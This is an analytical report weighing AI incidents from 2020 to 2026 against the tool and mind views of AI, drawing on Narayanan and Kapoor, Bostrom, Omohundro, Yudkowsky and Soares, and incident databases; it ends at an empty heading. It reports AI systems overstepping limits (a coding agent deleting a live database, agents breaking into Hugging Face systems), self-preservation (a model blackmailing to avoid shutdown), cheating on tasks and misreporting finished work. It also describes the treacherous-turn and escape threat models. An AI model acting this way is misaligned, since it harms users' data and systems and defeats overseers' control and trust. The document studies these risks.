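# AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 compared with what the tool and mind views of AI predict

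## Two views of AI and what counts as an incident

The tool view and the mind view are two accounts of what artificial intelligence (AI) is, and they lead people to explain the same harm differently. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software over many steps) from the firm Replit deleted a company's live database. Someone who holds the tool view would blame poor supervision, because somebody gave a program the power to erase records and nobody checked what it would do, while someone who holds the mind view would say that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

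On the tool view, AI is an instrument or a normal technology that people and organisations control, and its harms trace back to their choices. On the mind view, advanced AI is best understood as a mind or a new species with its own goals, and it can start harms that nobody chose. People who hold different views may therefore agree on all the facts of an incident and still disagree about where the harm began. The incidents of 2020 to 2026 can be used to compare the two views, as long as the terms used to classify the incidents do not assume that either view is correct.

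### The tool view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the tool view at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

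Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, often rank species on a single scale of intelligence and place future AI above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has a good definition of intelligence for comparing species, let alone a one-dimensional measure. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their remote ancestors but have vastly more power because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

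Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue for control, though they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising. In their account, people lose control in two steps. Greater capability first gives an AI system greater power, and that power then escapes human direction. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they rely on alignment, the effort to make a system act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene at the first step, with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its task needs. In the database case, that rule would have denied the coding agent permission to erase live records.

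The authors leave military AI out of their analysis and describe what they see as the median outcome, without claiming certainty. They grant that leading models have already shown some deception, which they regard as an engineering problem. They call catastrophic misalignment, where an advanced system acts against its makers' or users' intent on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further observation could settle it.

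Others hold the view more loosely. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the start-up World Labs, told a conference panel in August 2026 that "every tool is a double-edged sword" (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, CNN, 2026). She objected to both "doomerism" and utopian talk. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been harsher, dismissing the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's extinction warnings as unscientific and harmful, according to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026). People can reject those warnings without thinking AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect normal AI to cause serious problems, including mass surveillance, inequality and concentrated power, and they want regulation wherever market incentives fall short.

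### The mind view

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, brought a mild version of the mind view to a wide audience at the TED conference in April 2024. He said the word "tools" no longer captured what AI systems can do and, as quoted in Quartz, proposed thinking of them "as we might a new kind of digital species". He told the audience not to take this "too literally", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of *Microsoft Executive Says AI Is a “New Kind of Digital Species”* (2024). Microsoft AI's page about the talk, *What is AI anyway?*, describes the species as a metaphor. Suleyman wanted the image to help people contain AI and keep human agency at the centre, an aim that Narayanan and Kapoor share.

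Hinton means it literally. Mint's *Godfather of AI warns AI systems are turning into ‘alien beings’*, from August 2025, quotes him saying in an interview that AI systems are "real beings" and "can make plans of their own", including plans to blackmail anyone who wants to switch them off. The remark echoed an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail under threat of shutdown. In the abstract of a lecture at MIT, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton disputes the idea that AI systems cannot have "genuine desires". In June 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that he believed they were "already conscious". That October he repeated the phrase about alien beings and joined hundreds of scientists calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He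 is less sure about the future, and when reporters asked him in August 2026 what AI will be like in ten years, he said that "nobody really has a clue", according to Egan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their argument does not require AI to be conscious. One premise, which Soares discussed with Yascha Mounk in an interview for Persuasion, is that engineers grow an AI rather than build it. They train it on data and examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so it may have aims they never chose.

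The other premise concerns "wanting". In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI wants something when it behaves as though it does, by steering reliably towards an outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. It may or may not have human-style feelings. A companion essay, *The Road to Wanting*, treats wanting as a matter of degree. A rock rolling downhill wants nothing in this sense. A thermostat shows the faintest trace of wanting because it keeps a house within a few degrees in varied weather, but if its sensor sticks at a low reading, it will run the heater for ever. A digger wasp shows more, since it changes its routine after an experimenter has moved its prey two or three times. A beaver shows more still, since it tries different twigs until the dam stops leaking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that planning is useful, so processes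 that select for success, such as evolution, tend to produce it, and behaviour becomes more like wanting as the planning improves.

Their definition is easy to satisfy, which weakens it as a test. A simple program could keep asking a language model that only answers questions how to get past the next obstacle, then carry out each answer. Together they would pursue a target persistently, although the model by itself pursued nothing. A defender of the definition can reply that people have to live with whatever the pair does. This is a fair point about danger, but it doesn't explain where the target came from.

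Many people combine the two views, which are partly about different periods. Yudkowsky and Soares make their central claim about machines better than the best human at every mental task, while Narayanan and Kapoor write about AI now and in the foreseeable future. Someone can therefore consistently regard today's chatbots as tools and fear what may follow them. Others mix the views when describing a single event. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan that the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were "amoral" and "just trying to complete their goals", but did not say who had set those goals.

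### The terms for sorting events

The table gives the meanings that the comparison relies on. The examples are simplified.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system has a part in harm or near harm | A hospital program misses an infection and the patient falls gravely ill |
| Hazard | An event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so | A tester finds that a medical chatbot recommends a lethal dose, before any patient has used it |
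| Realised harm | A consequence that a real party suffers, as opposed to a demonstration that harm is possible | A shop loses a week of orders |
| Misuse | Harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about | A fraudster clones a daughter's voice to get money from her parents |
| Accident | Harm that nobody intended, from error, poor design, poor deployment or malfunction | A driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian |
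| Agent | An AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps instead of only answering | A program searches for flights, compares them and pays for one |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well on the measure of a task by means its designers did not want | A game-playing boat circles to collect points and never finishes the race |
| Overreach | Steps an agent had no permission to take, in order to complete a task that people gave it | An agent told to fix a fault uses a password it has found to enter a closed server |
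| Harm from the system's own goals | Harm that begins with an objective no person gave the system | An agent that nobody told to stay running copies itself onto a stranger's machines to avoid shutdown, and disables them |

The meaning of "incident" is less settled than it appears in the table. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, held expert discussions on a definition for more than 18 months. According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an AI incident is an event or series of events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to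 such harm is a hazard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether the harm is actual or potential.

Some definitions of an incident are broader than the OECD's. According to Perset and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, covers "harms or near harms". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes any event that "did or could have caused harm". If an engineer stopped a coding agent a second before it erased a database, the OECD would class this as a hazard, Wei and Heim would call it an incident, and the AI Incident Database could list it as a near harm.

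The definition of an incident can bias the comparison. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, one of the cases Hinton relies on, was a test. A definition limited to realised harm excludes such tests, while one that includes every demonstration lets a laboratory add to the record by running more of them. Labelling realised harm separately lets readers look at the record with or without the tests. The OECD's definition also groups "development, use or malfunction" together and does not distinguish events by whose objective led to them, so anyone comparing the two views has to make that judgement separately.

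"Misalignment" has no row in the table because people use it for two different things. Narayanan and Kapoor use it when a system does what it was designed or told to do, but the objective someone gave it didn't capture what they meant. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about objectives that nobody stated at all. Reward hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category. In the boat race that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the designers chose the points system, but nobody wanted the circling it produced.

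### Why overreach is not the same as having goals of one's own

Most of the dispute about 2026 is over this distinction. That summer, a group of AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae reported that the technology community split over the episode. Some people saw it as a sign of worse to come, while others accused them of attributing human traits to systems that only follow instructions. If the agents were overreaching, both sides were partly right, because overreaching agents follow an instruction by pursuing the task they were given, but they also do things that no one allowed.

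The mind view's own test does not distinguish a machine that overreaches in serving its makers' purpose from one that pursues a purpose of its own. In a post titled *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares says that nobody would speak of a blender wanting to blend apples, but that people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. For him, the difference is that the machine keeps returning to its target whatever gets in the way. The imaginary blender is still doing what its makers built it to do, and it would pass the test just as well if it had picked that purpose itself.

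In a note to *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish what an AI's makers want from what the AI steers towards. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion, whereas the machine searched through possible moves and steered the game towards a win. It would be a mistake to credit Deep Blue with a wish to make its engineers famous. One can add that the engineers had also chosen the machine's goal of winning at chess.

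Agents make it harder to distinguish overreach from harm caused by a system's own goals, because long tasks lead them to form intermediate aims. A coding agent may try to obtain a password without being told to, because it needs the password to make a repair that somebody requested. This report counts such a step as overreach, even if it is alarming, because it serves a person's goal. Harm from the system's own goals requires an objective that does not serve the assigned task, continues after the task is over, or works against it. Investigators can look for such an objective by checking whether the behaviour stops once the task is complete or withdrawn.

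Merging overreach with another category would decide the comparison by definition. If every forbidden step counted as evidence that the system had its own goal, any agent that ignored a restriction would support the mind view, even one that had only been given a vague instruction and too much access. Counting every such step as an ordinary accident would let the tool view explain any agent failure. Overreach can still be harmful and bear on the comparison when it is kept separate. A defender of the mind view can reasonably say that dogged pursuit of an assigned task is an early form of goal-directed behaviour, and a defender of the tool view can point to the person who set the task and the permissions. How much weight each reply deserves depends on what the two sides expected beforehand.

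This report first describes what each view predicts. It then explains how to select incident records and allow for what they miss, and gives rules for deciding who or what caused an event. It applies those rules first to the general databases and then to the hard cases: chatbots and vulnerable users, cyberattacks that AI carries out for people, agent failures in ordinary use, and break-ins by agents during testing. The final section discusses how far the results should shift a reader's confidence in either view.

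## Stating what each view predicts

An incident can count for or against a view of AI only if someone has first written down what the view predicts. "AI is a tool" and "AI is a mind" are too vague to test, because a person could repeat either sentence after any accident. Each view needs predictions that an investigator could find false, such as that an agent will stop when its operators tell it to. These predictions should come from people who hold the view, since critics tend to pick the version that is easiest to refute.

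### What Narayanan and Kapoor expect

In Part III of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the tool view's account of harm from accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. They hold developers and deployers mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and they think market forces often give companies enough reason to do so. The tool view therefore predicts that someone who investigates an accident will find a developer or deployer who could have prevented it with better testing, tighter access or closer monitoring.

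An arms race, in their sense, is a contest in which rivals deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight. They see the same problem in the history of American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, where companies cut corners until regulation made them bear the cost. Their modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and leads on safety outcomes, whereas Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively and did worse. The example suggests that companies with similar technology should have different incident records, with worse records at companies that take less care.

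In Narayanan and Kapoor's account of misuse, the harm comes from the person who combines steps that are harmless on their own. A fraudster may gather public profiles, pick a target and ask a language model for a persuasive email, and the model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or for theft. They therefore expect people to keep getting round models' training to refuse harmful requests, and they look instead to defences such as email filters and browser protections. They do not predict that misuse will stay rare. In May 2026, they pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. They argue that the amount of damage depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

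"AI as Normal Technology" bases its treatment of misalignment on how organisations come to trust a machine. It gives the example of a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store "as quickly as possible". If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone let it make an important decision. Over-literal behaviour should therefore surface early, in minor failures. The paper also considers a system that behaves well under test and turns harmful once it has power. It predicts that developers will have the advantage over such a system, because they can examine its internals and put several layers of defence around it.

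### Instrumental goals and the treacherous turn

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early case for the mind view's predictions. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He illustrated the idea with a chess-playing robot in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

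The robot chooses whatever action is most likely to win it games of chess. Being switched off would end its games, so it rates that outcome as very bad and acts to prevent it, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. If more computing power would win more games, it has a reason to take some, even without a programmed hunger for power, and it has no built-in reason to care whom this hurts. It also has a reason to guard its goal, since it would win less chess if somebody reprogrammed it to prefer draughts.

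Aims of this sort are instrumental goals, which a system pursues as means to something else, whereas it pursues a final goal for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into a general thesis. He held that some means, such as continuing to exist and keeping one's goals unchanged, improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People commonly have good reason to fill out a tax return, he observed, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. He also thought that an agent becomes more likely to recognise such means as its intelligence rises, other things being equal, which gives the mind view a prediction about capability.

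The chess robot is overreaching when it grabs computing power for a match its owners want it to play. If it keeps resisting after they call off the match, its resistance no longer counts as overreach.

Bostrom's best-known prediction is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014) reprints the passage describing it from his book *Superintelligence*. The passage begins with years of useful automation and occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic and a military drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the controlling AI. Engineers build smarter systems, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, find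 it cooperative, and let it out, and it attacks once it is strong enough to win.

The system need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Eventually the AI becomes capable enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it cannot yet get away with this, it may hide the idea until it can.

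If Bostrom is right, the gradual record of reliability that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is no protection against the strongest systems, because a system that planned to turn against people would pass every stage. He also predicted that weak systems would behave well, so good behaviour does little to distinguish his account from its rivals until the systems are strong. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an online essay, treats the fact that current AIs seem "really nice and somewhat naive" as evidence against the classic story of lost control. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also rates most current models as fairly well aligned, but its title gives the opposite outlook.

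### When each prediction applies

All these authors limit their predictions to particular conditions. Omohundro describes what systems will do "once they get sufficiently powerful", and Bostrom's treacherous turn comes when the AI "gets sufficiently strong". Neither author gives a number for this threshold. A 2023 chatbot that could do little more than answer questions met neither condition, so its failure to resist shutdown is little evidence for or against their predictions.

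Yudkowsky and Soares say more about the period before superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They expect any clear disaster that people survive to come from "a much dumber AI", perhaps one that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon. They also expect weaker systems to show signs that people can dismiss, such as escape attempts that happen a small fraction of the time and only in contrived lab scenarios. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* draws the line between failures people can learn from and failures that kill the observer.

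People who hold the mind view therefore disagree about what weak systems should do. Some expect early and clumsy versions of the dangerous behaviour, while others expect them to look safe until the turn. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates the second expectation with early safety arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, and finds it less convincing now that AI systems have proved very good at some things and poor at others. Anyone who scores the mind view has to choose between these versions before looking at the incident record.

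In a guide to their essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, often ask them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". For Alexander, a central point of disagreement is whether AI will improve its own design in a self-reinforcing loop. If the loop started later than 2027, the scenario's date would be wrong, but its account of what very capable systems do could still be right. Kokotajlo's record shows that a forecaster can be good at one kind of prediction and poor at another. Narayanan and Kapoor call his 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and say he has conceded that those about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way.

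The tool view also has a time limit. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they write "We do not know" about what comes after it. Their predictions cover the whole period from 2020 to 2026, whereas the mind view's boldest predictions cover it only if some recent systems count as strong. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Such agents come closer to Omohundro's condition than any chatbot did, though reasonable people can disagree about whether they meet it.

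### The predictions side by side

The table lists the mind view's predictions separately for weak and strong systems. The entries for weak systems follow Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect early signs.

| What to check | Tool view | Mind view, weak systems | Mind view, strong systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the harm | An attacker, or a developer or deployer who made a mistake | Mostly people, as on the tool view | Often the system, in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it |
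| Whether a human decision explains it | Yes: a particular choice about access, testing, instructions or oversight | Usually, for ordinary mishaps | Only the decision to build or release the system |
| Whether ordinary safeguards fix it | Yes: limited access, monitoring and outside defences prevent most repeats | Partly: retraining makes the behaviour rarer but does not remove it | No: the system works around barriers |
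| Whether the system persists after being told to stop | Seldom, and operators can still shut it down | Occasionally, mostly in artificial tests | Yes, because stopping would defeat its goal |
| Whether it conceals | Sometimes, and developers get better at catching it | Sometimes, and clumsily | Yes, until it no longer needs to |
| Whether different developers' systems do the same | Only where they share a design or a careless practice | Yes, as scattered early signs | Yes, whatever the design |
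| How frequency changes with capability | Accidents per use fall as control improves; misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more | Ordinary mishaps fall while early signs increase | Severe harm from the system's own goals appears suddenly |

Some of the entries for the tool view are inferences. The entry on stopping extends what happens to the paperclip robot to AI systems in general, and the entry on different developers extends the comparison of self-driving car companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could reject either inference without giving up their main claim.

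In the first three rows, the tool view's predictions are similar to the mind view's predictions for weak systems, so an ordinary accident involving a weak system does not help distinguish the views. Persistence after an order to stop distinguishes them better, because designers almost never want it and the mind view gives a specific reason to expect it from strong systems. Similar behaviour across developers is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares point to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI that cheated on technical tasks, which fits their claim that the problem comes from how AI companies grow their systems. But if companies train their models in much the same way, someone who holds the tool view can attribute the cheating to the shared method. Narayanan and Kapoor call one such method, reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards a single objective over a long period, notorious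 for producing misaligned behaviour.

The concealment row should cover only cases in which a system hides something from people who could correct it and the hiding helps it carry on with an action they would have stopped. Under a looser definition, nearly every system would appear to conceal things. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. That is bad work and perhaps dishonest, but a system could do it just because its training rewarded reports that looked good. Some intermediate cases will remain even under the strict definition. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, places current cases in "a gray area between unintentional harmful actions and persistent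 harmful goals". For example, a model may use blackmail only as a means to some other end.

### What both views expect

Most AI incidents will not help anyone choose between the two views. Criminals will use AI for fraud and deepfakes, and companies will release buggy software, whether AI is a tool or a mind in the making. Bostrom put the truck crash and the stray drone into his story because he expected ordinary mishaps to come first and engineers to reduce them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the terrorist's biological weapon as an example of what a relatively weak AI might lead to. Someone who holds the tool view would also have predicted all of these, and would classify them as accidents or misuse.

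Ten thousand voice-cloning scams are therefore no better evidence for the tool view than ten, as long as both sides expected many. Such scams may well deserve most of a government's attention anyway. Incidents help decide between the views when the two sides would have predicted different things, such as when an agent carries on after its operators withdraw the task, or when a safeguard stops one company's system but fails against a more capable system with the same permissions.

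### How predictions go wrong

It is easy to make a prediction fit an incident that has already happened. For example, some chatbots flattered vulnerable users and fed their delusions. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that these harms surprised most observers, and argue from this that nobody can foresee a technology's effects on society from its design. Yudkowsky and Soares list the same harms among the warning signs that AI companies cannot fix what they do not understand. Both explanations are reasonable, but both came after the events. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote before 2020, so the whole record can test their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares published their warning-shots essay that August. Most of the period had passed before either pair wrote, so later incidents are a fairer test of their views.

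People also test predictions that neither view makes. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI will never deceive anyone or break out of its confines. They grant that deception happens, and they class an agent that "escapes" and copies itself as a misalignment risk. One such case would not refute their view, but a series of cases that ordinary defences failed to stop would. Critics of the mind view sometimes look for hatred or a wish for revenge, find none, and conclude that nothing is wrong. But Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine have a goal and be able to plan, and he warned against reading human passions into machines. He quoted Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though a giant insect would share the artist's tastes.

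A view can also become so flexible that it fits any outcome. Someone who holds the mind view could treat misbehaviour as an early sign and good behaviour as a system biding its time. A 2014 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions predicted that critics would seize on weak points in Bostrom's reasoning about doom, though its author found the conclusion disturbing if Bostrom was right. The tool view has the same weakness. Somebody always built the system and gave it access, so a determined defender could trace any harm to that person. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they call it a very weak claim. Such a claim is hard to refute, and incidents can add little support for it.

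Putting rough probabilities on outcomes prevents this, because the probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose a follower of Bostrom gives a 90 per cent chance that a weak system will behave well throughout a test. That leaves 10 per cent for misbehaviour, so if weak systems misbehave in test after test, the results count against this version of the mind view, even though they might support the version that expects early signs. Likewise, if someone who holds the tool view expects an approval step to prevent nine repeats in ten and it prevents only two, the result counts against their view. A record with few incidents would be harder to interpret, a problem covered under weighing the evidence.

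### The dispute over the normal-technology forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and critics say some have already failed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their self-interest. These forecasts matter to the tool view because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be much easier to control if it cannot far surpass people assisted by AI.

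Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so nothing suggests that humans are near the limit. A critic writing in 2026 called both forecasts baseless and on their way to being falsified. The critic cited Forecasting Research Institute findings that language models had overtaken the median forecaster among the public and trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding records, by about 20 per cent. On a straight-line projection, the models would catch up by mid-2027. On persuasion, the critic cited a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, out-argued humans in most one-to-one debates. The critic also said that chatbots had been linked to several suicides.

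This evidence does not refute the forecasts as worded. The forecast about elections concerns trained people, especially in teams, so overtaking the median member of the public does not settle it. A projected tie does not settle it either, though it suggests that the forecast may prove wrong. Winning a debate changes what people say they believe, but the forecast about persuasion concerns getting them to act against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected on these grounds to tests in which the subjects risked little, such as a £20 bonus that they could give up to charity, and they would presumably say the same of any result about donations. The suicides are closer to what the forecast describes, since the people involved died, but they offer no comparison with what a trained human could have done, and the chatbot's part in each death needs separate investigation.

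Narayanan and Kapoor answered Alexander in their AI as Normal Technology guide in 2025, before the later criticism. They said he had assumed that biology fixes human ability, an idea they reject. People forecast better with better polls, training and tools, and some of those improvements may come from AI. They still doubted that forecasting resembles chess, where faster calculation gives the machine a decisive lead. The reply clears up a misunderstanding, but it also makes the forecast harder to test. If the human team may use any AI it likes, a machine working alone can hardly beat it by much, since the team can copy the machine's answer. The original wording, which specifies "simple automated tools", sets a fairer test, and Narayanan and Kapoor should be held to it.

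The critic has a better case on software. The essay said that AI products still needed a great deal of manual coding, up to a million lines for social media recommendation systems, but by 2026 some companies' engineers wrote little code by hand. Kapoor and Narayanan's later comments partly reflect this change. When Google announced in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code, but they accepted that the experiment added to the evidence of agents working on their own for long periods. According to a participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan had told an interviewer that he would significantly revise his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out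 of the box in 2025 or 2026.

If the tool view's forecast of AI ability proved wrong, its case that AI is easy to control would be weaker. But the error would not show whether a particular harm began with the AI or its user, since a very persuasive AI might still be doing what a fraudster told it to do.

### A worked example

Suppose a headline from 2026 reads "Clinic's booking agent cancels hundreds of appointments overnight", and nobody making the comparison has read further. Supporters of each view can write down what they expect the full report to contain.

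The tool view predicts that the clinic let the agent cancel appointments in bulk without approval, or that a manager gave it a vague instruction such as "clear the backlog". It also predicts that the agent stopped when staff withdrew its access, and that its log shows the cancellations. If the view is right, requiring approval should prevent a repeat, and other clinics that use the same model with an approval step should have had few similar failures.

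Someone who holds the mind view first has to say whether this agent counts as strong. If it does not, Bostrom's account also predicts an ordinary error of judgement, so a report of one should not favour either view. If it does, they should say how often reports like this will reveal an aim that has nothing to do with bookings. In such a case, the agent might have cleared the calendar to free computing time for itself, opened a second account after staff closed the first, and altered the log. Agents from other developers, with different jobs, should sometimes do similar things. One report of an ordinary error would be weak evidence against this prediction, but many such reports about strong agents that had the opportunity to resist would count heavily against it.

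The two sides should also agree in advance on how to treat awkward findings. If the agent used a receptionist's password to cancel the appointments because it was trying to clear the backlog, that is overreach, and neither side should claim the case as a clear win. If the agent carried on after a manager typed "stop", the investigators should check whether it received the message, since it can't have defied an order it never received.

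## Choosing incident records and allowing for what they miss

Nobody has a complete list of AI incidents to check these predictions against. The public lists rest mainly on news reports, so an event is usually counted only if a journalist notices it and an editor or a program then picks up the story. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this citizen reporting. The alternatives are mandatory reporting, which regulations require of organisations, and voluntary reporting, which is optional but often has guidelines. The lists also differ in what they count and how they find it, so a careless choice of list can decide which view appears to predict better.

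### Five public records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives each incident a number and attaches the reports about it. Members of the public submit material, and human editors decide what to admit. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or search in other languages. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a hundred or so people read.

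The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The system adds articles to an event for four days, so a later article about it is likely to become a separate entry. The monitor's total can also fall. For example, the OECD's *AIM* page showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from 14 September 2026, but the OECD showed about 17,048 when the newest entry was from 16 September.

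The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. It includes controversies as well as incidents, so it can cover disputes about an algorithm even when there was no single dramatic event.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify AIID's reports by cause, type of harm and severity, and adds no events of its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check in which two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement score on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Several models scored at least as high when compared with the labels the experts settled on after discussion. A model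 that matches the experts' score can still be unreliable, because that score was low.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry, AIR, of events in which agents or other autonomous machines act, come under attack or produce output that people act on. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations. They collected 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record must have a working source and a supporting quotation. AIR marks whether a real party suffered harm and whether the agent itself acted, so it suits this comparison better than the general lists. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a conflict of interest in deciding what to collect and how to label it.

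| Record | What it counts | How entries arrive | Size and date | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm, with the reports about it | People submit reports and editors review them | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 | Has this kind of event happened, and what did people report? |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles about an incident or hazard | Language models sort a news feed | About 17,000 to 17,600 in mid-September 2026 | Which AI harms and fears are in the news? |
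| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Curators select from public sources | Running since June 2019 | What have people objected to, even without a single datable event? |
| MIT tracker | An AIID incident with new labels | Language models classify AIID's reports | Draws on AIID | What mix of causes and harms do AIID's reports describe? |
| AIR | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability that involves an agent | A curator reviews material from 17 kinds of source | 487 records up to 5 September 2026 | How have agents failed, and did anyone suffer harm? |

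These totals measure different things, so the OECD's larger figure does not mean that it has found twelve times as many harms as AIID. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches in the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. AIID had 12 matches, but a few summarised harm to large groups, so the search program estimated that there were between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations behind them.

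Editors cannot fully solve this problem, because some harms don't divide clearly into separate incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Many of the families' children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. AIID's editors have proposed the term "variant" for an incident that repeats a known one with the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

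### How an event becomes a record

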